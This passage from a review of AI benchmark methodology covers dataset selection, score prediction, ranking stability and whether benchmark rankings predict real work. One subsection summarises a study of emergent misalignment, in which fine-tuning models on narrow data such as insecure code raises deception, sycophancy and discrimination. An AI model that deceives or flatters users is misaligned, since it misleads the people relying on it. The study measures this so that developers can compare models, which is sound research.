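Random selection also did well. For time series, its rho averaged about 0.92 over subsets of 2 to 20 datasets, compared with 0.95 for the best method. For recommender systems, no method beat random selection on this measure.

Gusev and Zaytsev attribute the failure to the dataset descriptions. In a simulation, farthest-first selection clearly beat random selection when datasets with similar descriptions also had similar model rankings. Its advantage almost disappeared when random noise hid that relationship. The recommender datasets were described by features such as size and item popularity, which apparently have little to do with which model does best.

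They also proved a limit on how far any dataset can be from its nearest selected neighbour, but it has little practical value. With p features, the limit is smaller than the distance between the two most different datasets only if the selection contains more than 3^p datasets, which is about 387 million for the 18 features of the recommender data.

A set of datasets that preserves the overall order can also fail to identify the best model. On the language tasks, farthest-first selection agreed better with the full ranking than random selection did, but was worse at placing the best model near the top. Its average score for this was about 0.44, compared with 0.64 for random selection, where 1 means the best model always came first. A developer can use a few varied datasets to discard weak models, but needs more to choose among the strongest ones.

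### Predicting scores without running the benchmark

Another way to save effort is to predict the missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 language models on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the possible scores available. Their program, BenchPress, fills in the rest. It converts percentages to log odds, puts all benchmarks on a common scale and predicts

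score = overall average + model's strength + benchmark's easiness + correction

Without the correction, every benchmark would rank the models in the same order. The correction describes each model and each benchmark by two numbers, multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. Using two numbers gave the best predictions of hidden scores, and using more made the predictions worse. The researchers found that the main pattern in the completed scores was general ability. A weaker pattern separated coding and long-text tasks from competition mathematics and web search.

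With half of a model's known scores hidden, the program's median error was 4.6 points. It ordered 92.1% of pairs of models correctly when their true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, and 83.8% when all pairs except exact ties were counted. Because these percentages are medians over benchmarks, the accuracy for pairs less than five points apart can only be estimated roughly. It is about 56%, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

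A stricter test predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using other models' scores only if those models had been released earlier. The median error was 9.20 points when one score of the new model was known, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. The last figure understates the error in the actual predictions, because the researchers counted known scores as predictions with no error. For a model with 25 scores, knowing ten would automatically make 40% of the errors zero.

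BenchPress can only extend patterns in past scores, so it fails when a new model differs unexpectedly from earlier ones. It can't detect when a model has memorized a benchmark or has a new weakness. The best set of benchmarks to run also depends on the scores collected so far, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos advise repeating the selection whenever the collection changes.

AI ability may have more than two dimensions, even though two numbers were enough here. The models ranged from a billion parameters to the best of early 2026, and across such a wide range, differences in general ability outweigh other differences, as they did in the historical series of image architectures. The benchmarks may also share a bias towards tasks that are easy to score.

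### Why a varied suite is easier to disturb

The more varied a suite's tasks are, the less stable its rankings tend to be. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) explains this by comparing a suite to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some suites, such as HELM, rank each model by how often it beats other models on the tasks.

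Suppose a benchmark tests models A and B on five tasks. A wins three and B wins two, so A ranks first. The benchmark's builders then add a weaker model, C. The order is A, B, C on the three tasks that A won and B, C, A on the other two.

| Model | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

B now ranks first, even though neither A nor B has changed and C finished last, because adding C gave B five more wins and A only three. If all five tasks had ranked the models in the same order, adding C could not have changed the order of A and B.

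Counting only the tasks on which A and B meet would keep A ahead, but this method can fail with three models. In the reading, mathematics and programming example, A beats B on two tasks out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so nobody wins. A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 shows that the problem is general. With at least three models and three tasks, no rule for combining rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

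- It works for every possible set of task rankings.
- It puts one model above another whenever every task does.
- No single task always decides the result.
- The order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task.

Averaging scores avoids this problem, because C's scores don't affect the averages of A and B. But the ranking then depends on how spread out the scores on each task are. Suppose A gets 90 and 60 on two tasks and B gets 80 and 68, so A leads on average by 75 to 74. If half the labels on the first task are replaced with random ones, A's lead there shrinks from 10 points to 5, while B's 8-point lead on the other task stays the same. B now ranks first, although the models' order on each task hasn't changed.

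Zhang and Hardt measured both properties on real suites. Their diversity score is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. To measure sensitivity, they searched for the irrelevant changes that would disturb the ranking most. SuperGLUE, a suite of language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and the changes they found could reverse the order of 12% of the pairs of models. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and the changes could reverse 54% of the pairs.

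Diversity and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96 across the suites that average scores and 0.61 across the suites that count wins. In the suites that count wins, the search added weaker models to the top fifth. Both correlations come from plots that also include two artificial extremes, one suite that repeats a single task and one with random scores.

These results show how far a ranking could move in the worst case, not how far it usually moves. Some of the cases are extreme, since the search could randomize up to about 99% of the labels in a task, which almost removes that task from the average. The results also don't show that narrow suites are better. A suite that repeats one task a hundred times is perfectly stable but gives no information about any other task.

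A more varied suite needs more datasets. If item noise is negligible, the reliability formula implies that doubling the variance of the model-by-benchmark effects doubles the number of benchmarks needed for the same reliability.

### A benchmark for emergent misalignment

Designers of safety benchmarks face the same choices. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave harmfully in response to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested which models are most prone to it by fine-tuning eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after fine-tuning, using 3,202 test items. Their score is the increase in bad behaviour as a share of the largest increase possible.

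Averaged over all datasets and behaviours, the scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Those two models were at or near the ends of the ranking for every behaviour, but the order of the others depended on the behaviour. The table shows two models with similar averages.

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 |
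| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 |

A developer worried about deception would prefer Qwen3-32B, while one worried about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) would prefer Gemma-3-4B. Across all eight models, the deception and sycophancy rankings have a rho of only 0.31, and 11 of the 28 pairs of models are in opposite orders.

The choice of test questions also affects which training datasets look dangerous. Many earlier studies measured emergent misalignment with the same eight open-ended questions. When Domingues and colleagues compared the harm done by the 13 datasets, 21% of the pairs ranked in opposite orders on those eight questions and on the broader test. After training on insecure code, the models gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions on average, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the broader test.

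The researchers left out one training dataset at a time and ranked the models again, to check that no single dataset determined the order. This is a fairly weak test, because each new ranking shares 12 of the 13 datasets with the original. Ranking the models on six of the datasets and then on the other seven would better show whether the order would hold for new training data. Each model would also need several training runs per dataset, because the study used only one and couldn't separate the effect of a dataset from random variation between runs.

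## Whether benchmark rankings predict performance in use

People who choose a model from a ranking want to know whether it will do better than lower-ranked models at their own work. Predictive validity is the agreement between the order of models on a benchmark and their order on later, independent work. Researchers usually measure it with a rank correlation.

The work also needs a score, such as the share of jobs that a client accepts. That score has chance errors of its own, which lower the correlation anyone can observe:

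observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of benchmark × reliability of work score)

A low correlation between benchmark scores and work scores can come from a poor measure of the work. For example, if the true correlation is 0.9 and the benchmark's reliability is 0.9, but the work score's reliability is only 0.3 because evaluators judged few jobs, the observed correlation will be about 0.47. Because results from real work are scarce, most studies compare a benchmark with a second, more practical test.

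### Practical image datasets

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 ImageNet-pretrained architectures on each of six datasets collected to solve practical problems. They tuned the settings extensively. The architectures' ImageNet accuracies ranged from 57% to 83%.

The third column of the table shows how many points networks above 70% on ImageNet gained on each dataset for every extra point on ImageNet. The last two columns give Spearman's rho across all 19 networks, first between each dataset and ImageNet, then between each dataset and the average of the other five practical datasets.

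| Dataset | Classes | Gain per ImageNet point | Rho with ImageNet | Rho with the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera traps | 15 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Proteins under the microscope | 28 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Melanoma | 2 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 5 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Land use from satellites | 10 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

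Networks that scored ten points higher on ImageNet scored about 3 points higher on proteins, 1 point higher on camera traps and at most half a point higher on the other four datasets. Most networks already scored above 99% on the satellite images, which left little room for improvement. Scores on the eye-disease images could still improve, and extra training data and more varied alterations of the training images clearly raised them, but newer architectures made almost no difference.

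Kornblith and colleagues found a strong correlation after fine-tuning on 12 datasets, all of which came from the web, several from the same photo site. Fang and colleagues found it again when they ran their own procedure on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, so neither the procedure nor a small number of classes explains the difference between the two studies' results. The source of the images is a plausible explanation, though the study can't prove it.

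The gains above 70% are also uncertain because they come from a small and fairly narrow group of networks. When the researchers added two newer networks, the gain on camera traps rose from 0.11 to 0.28. The gain stayed below 0.1 on the four datasets where it had been lowest.

For five of the six practical datasets, the average over the other five predicted the order of the networks better than ImageNet did, although the difference was tiny for proteins and melanoma. The comparison somewhat favours the average, which contains less noise than a single score. Even so, it is striking that results on leaf disease, proteins and satellite images helped predict which network would be best at recognizing animals.

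On the melanoma images, the networks' ranking matched their ImageNet ranking fairly closely when they were scored by accuracy, but less closely when they were scored by AUC. AUC suits this data better because only 8.8% of the images showed a malignant growth, so a program that called every image harmless would be right 91% of the time.

### Tests that share a name

Language benchmarks are often named after a broad skill, which can lead people to assume that they predict performance on any task requiring it. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested this assumption for common sense. They ran 23 open models on four well-known common-sense benchmarks and on eight tasks that depend on unstated everyday knowledge, such as working out what someone wrongly believes or recognizing an indirect request.

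A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places on average. Two random orderings of 23 models would differ by about 7.7 places, so the benchmarks gave little guidance overall, though they predicted rankings on some tasks much better than on others. WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to, had a rho of 0.88 with the false-belief task, while some benchmarks had negative correlations with the task on implied meanings. The tasks had between 31 and about 200 items, so noise must account for part of the disagreement.

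Existing revisions of all four benchmarks, which removed faulty items or reworded sentences, predicted performance on the tasks no better than the originals. The reworded WinoGrande was a much worse predictor for false beliefs than the original, with a rho of 0.35.

In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) looked at why tests that are meant to measure the same skill disagree. They built a search tool that takes a description of a use, such as "solving puzzles", and finds matching items among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites. For uses that already had a dedicated benchmark, they ranked eight models on that benchmark and again on the items the tool found. They kept only uses for which human reviewers rated the found items at least partly relevant on average.

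Agreement between rankings ranged from good to negative. On questions about Hinduism, the top models on a multiple-choice test could rank almost last on text-completion items. Rankings from small samples of the same dedicated benchmark mostly agreed well, so small samples alone don't explain the reversals.

Reading the items suggested three causes. Sometimes the format or scoring rule differed, as with Hinduism. Sometimes two benchmarks used the same name for different tasks. For example, "solving puzzles" meant counting coloured objects in one and helping with a crossword in the other. Finally, some items tested a skill in isolation, such as writing a short function, while others tested it in a wider situation, such as a job interview.

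Coverage was also uneven. For writing functions in Python, 87% of the items the tool returned were relevant, compared with 10% for Go. A high "programming" score may therefore be weak evidence of skill in Go.

The inversions are good evidence that a shared name doesn't guarantee the same ranking, but weak evidence of how often rankings conflict. All eight models were small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers also used the search wording that found the items it scored best on, so the models may not all have answered the same items.

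### Ranking agents by how well their order transfers

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose making predictive validity the basis for ranking AI agents. They work on agents for industrial maintenance, which read sensor data and diagnose machines. They want to compare the order of agents on the benchmark with their order after three grades of shift:

- Mild: tasks held out at random from the same benchmark.
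- Moderate: a whole subset held out, for example ranking agents on chillers and testing the order on hydraulic pumps.
- Strong: the same tasks with new wording, renamed machines, shifted dates or irrelevant details.

Each agent would then receive a score of the form

score = α × average result - β × spread of its rank across the tests - γ × spread of its results across tasks

The last term is the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It would give odd results if tasks were marked only pass or fail. An agent that passes 80% of tasks has a range of 0, one that passes 70% has a range of 1, and one that passes 10% has a range of 0, so the term would penalize the 70% agent but not the 10% agent.

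The researchers haven't fixed the weights or run the study, but they have stated what would refute their position. One such result is a rank correlation of 0.85 or higher between the benchmark and the shifted tasks for at least two of the three grades, which would mean ordinary rankings already transfer well enough. This threshold needs a correction for noise, because the correlation between two random halves of a small benchmark can easily be below 0.85 without any shift.

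*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence so far. It compares teams' public rankings with their rankings on hidden tasks in a competition with 149 teams. On the planning track, the correlation (rho) between the two rankings was 0.69 for 20 teams, but those teams had only eight different public scores, so many were tied. On the execution track, rho was -0.13 for 13 teams, with a 95% interval from about -0.64 to 0.45, which is compatible with moderate agreement as well as with none.

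*Beyond Static Leaderboards* reports large drops in score. One agent passed 84.1% of tasks about bearings but 42.7% of tasks about motors. In another comparison, the score fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests were as vague as those of real operators. These drops don't show whether the order of the agents changed.

### Benchmarks built to match a purpose

If general benchmarks poorly predict performance on a particular job, builders can make a benchmark for that job. *SHELF*, by Bommarito (2026), is a benchmark for library work, with 62,899 documents that language models wrote to match given subjects, genres and audiences. Bommarito compared its ranking of embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers, with rankings on real passages from Project Gutenberg books and real university catalogue entries from LCSHBench.

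He set the rule for success after seeing the classification results but before running the other three kinds of task. Rho had to be at least 0.6, with a 95% interval above zero, on at least three of the four kinds of task and for both collections. All eight comparisons met both thresholds.

| Task | Rho with Gutenberg | Rho with LCSHBench |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying by subject | 0.870 | 0.765 |
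| Finding texts on a subject | 0.813 | 0.898 |
| Grouping texts by subject | 0.916 | 0.950 |
| Judging whether two texts share a subject | 0.907 | 0.942 |

The scores themselves didn't transfer. A simple word-based classifier trained on *SHELF* scored 0.88 on *SHELF* documents, but 0.32 on the Gutenberg passages and 0.41 on the catalogue records.

The preregistered rule makes this stronger evidence than a correlation chosen afterwards, but a threshold of 0.6 is low. On classification, about 18% of model pairs rank in opposite orders on *SHELF* and the catalogue records, compared with 8% on the two real collections. The models also ranged from weak older ones to recent ones, and without the three weakest, the lowest rho was 0.655, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.93. A library could use *SHELF* to rule out poor models for sorting by subject, but the comparison didn't cover genre or audience.

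Companies can also build tests from their own records. In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to make programming benchmarks for five groups of developers at Meta. Each task is a past change to the company's code. The model under test tries to write the change from its title and summary, and a language model compares the result with what the developers did.

The agent runs several Claude models on each draft benchmark. It accepts the draft only if stronger models lead weaker ones by at least 5 points and every model passes between 10% and 85% of the tasks. Otherwise it revises the draft, usually by choosing different code changes. People review each decision to accept a draft.

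Shahidi and colleagues then froze the five benchmarks, drew new tasks and tested two GPT models that had not been used to build the benchmarks. They also varied the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.7, which had run only at its default setting while the benchmarks were being built. On 552 paired tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5% (p = 0.004). Claude Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% at high reasoning effort and 54.4% at low effort (p = 0.002). In nine of the ten comparisons within single groups, the same model or effort level scored higher. Deliberately broken benchmarks, including one made of trivial code changes, failed the acceptance test.

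Engineers also reviewed 30 tasks and rated six poor. Of 58 verdicts by the grading model, they judged 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. In all five, the grading model had failed an answer for leaving out details that were not in the task.

These results show that a company can build a test sensitive enough to detect a known difference between models on its own code. They are weaker evidence that such a test finds the best model for that code, because the expected winner was the newer model or the higher effort setting. The acceptance rule could also lead a company to discard a correct result. In one group's first draft, a model from the bottom tier beat one from the middle tier twice, and the company rejected the draft. The result may have been due to chance or a fault in the draft, but the bottom-tier model may also have been better at that code.

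A company that already knows how some models perform at its work can use those results directly. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) reweights benchmark items so that the benchmark's ranking of models matches an outside ranking, such as one based on human judgments. Weights learned from small and medium-sized models were also used to rank much larger ones.

### Paid work

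*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined four benchmarks that imitate paid work, including GDPval, a set of professional tasks, alongside eight more academic tests. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and covered 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks averaged 0.79. A model's average score on the other eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in its score on a work-like benchmark.

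The eleven included the other work-like benchmarks, so the figure would probably be lower for academic tests alone. Release date also accounted for about half the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so benchmarks agree more when the models span a long period. Zhu therefore advises buyers to compare models from the same release window, where they should expect less agreement than 0.79.

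The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to real work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it has 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, together worth more than $140,000. Human evaluators judge whether an agent's result is at least as good as the one a professional was paid for.

Hills, in *Researchers Find AI Agents Fail at Most Real-World Remote Work Tasks*, lists the scores at launch: 2.5% for Manus (six projects), 2.1% for Grok 4 and Sonnet 4.5 (five each), 1.7% for GPT-5 (four), 1.3% for ChatGPT agent (three) and 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (two). Manus leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by only four projects, or 1.7 points, and that lead has a standard error of 1.2 points if the two agents completed no project in common. The launch ranking is therefore too noisy to use as evidence for or against any other ranking.

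Later models completed enough projects for a first comparison. The table combines results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* with scores on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified collected by the agency Digital Applied (2026).

| Model | Remote Labor Index | Projects out of 240 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | about 95% |
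| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 82.6% |

The three models rank in the same order on both, but that would happen by chance one time in six. Fable 5's lead of 18 projects is more than two standard errors, regardless of how much the models' successes overlapped. Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 is five projects and could be due to chance. The software scores also came from different testers, so the matching order is only weak evidence that the rankings agree.

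The models' leads on the software benchmark didn't predict the size of their leads on freelance projects. On the benchmark, Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were spaced about six points apart. But Fable 5 completed almost twice as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8, which completed a third more than GPT-5.5.

The index still doesn't measure how agents perform in deployment, because professionals had already finished every project and no client depended on the agent's version. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues list outcomes that would be stronger evidence, such as how often operators override an agent or receive a false alarm, but they have no such data for their own field.

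### A procedure for choosing a model

None of these studies tested whether buyers end up with better models by following a public ranking or by running their own tests. A sensible procedure for choosing a model therefore has to draw on separate results, some stronger than others. This applies, for example, to an insurer that wants a model to sort incoming letters into 60 categories.

The insurer should first state whether it is choosing a bare model or a finished product, which letters the system will handle, and what mistakes cost. Suppose 90% of letters are routine and 10% report an injury. Model A leads B by 3 points on routine letters and trails by 12 on injuries, so its overall lead is 0.9 × 3 - 0.1 × 12 = 1.5 points. If a mistake about an injury costs five times as much, the weighted difference becomes 0.9 × 3 - 5 × 0.1 × 12 = -3.3, and B is the better choice. The evidence for this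 step is good. The agent benchmarks ranked finished systems far more reliably than models, the melanoma result changed with the scoring rule, and *BenchBrowser* found ranking reversals between tests that shared a name.

Public rankings can narrow the field to a few candidates. Zhu's correlations and the *SHELF* results support using them to remove weak models, but not to choose among models that rank close together.

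Next, the insurer should draw a random sample of its own recent letters, including dull and badly written ones, and have experienced staff assign each one the right category. The evidence for this is moderate and mostly indirect. Fang and colleagues found that results on one practical dataset often predicted results on another better than ImageNet results did, and *Benchmark Factory* showed that tests built from a company's own records can detect known differences. Some verdicts in that study were faulty, so the insurer has reason to check some of the grading by hand.

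All the candidates should sort the same letters, so that the insurer can compare them in pairs. If two candidates disagree on 20% of 400 letters, the standard error of one's lead over the other is about 2.2 percentage points. This step is the best supported, because the arithmetic behind it matches results from many thousands of pairs of language models.

The sample should also cover all 60 categories and every source, such as each branch, scanned letters and e-mails. The insurer can sample rare categories more heavily and weight the results back to their true share. A trial with only ten categories could favour a different model. There is strong evidence that the number of classes can change the ranking of image architectures trained from scratch. The evidence is weaker for finished models, where the main danger is that the trial leaves out categories that a model handles badly. The X-ray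 studies support testing on several sources, although they measured falls in score and not changes in rank.

Finally, the insurer should test the finalists on letters that arrive after it has stopped adjusting prompts and settings. Suppose A led B by 5 points on the first 400 letters and leads by 2 on the next 400. The first lead was probably partly luck, and the second is smaller than its standard error, so the insurer can reasonably choose between A and B on price or speed. There is a strong case for using a fresh sample to correct for luck and tuning, but much less evidence on how rankings change as the work changes. The insurer should therefore repeat the test when it adds a new kind of policy or starts receiving letters from a new source.
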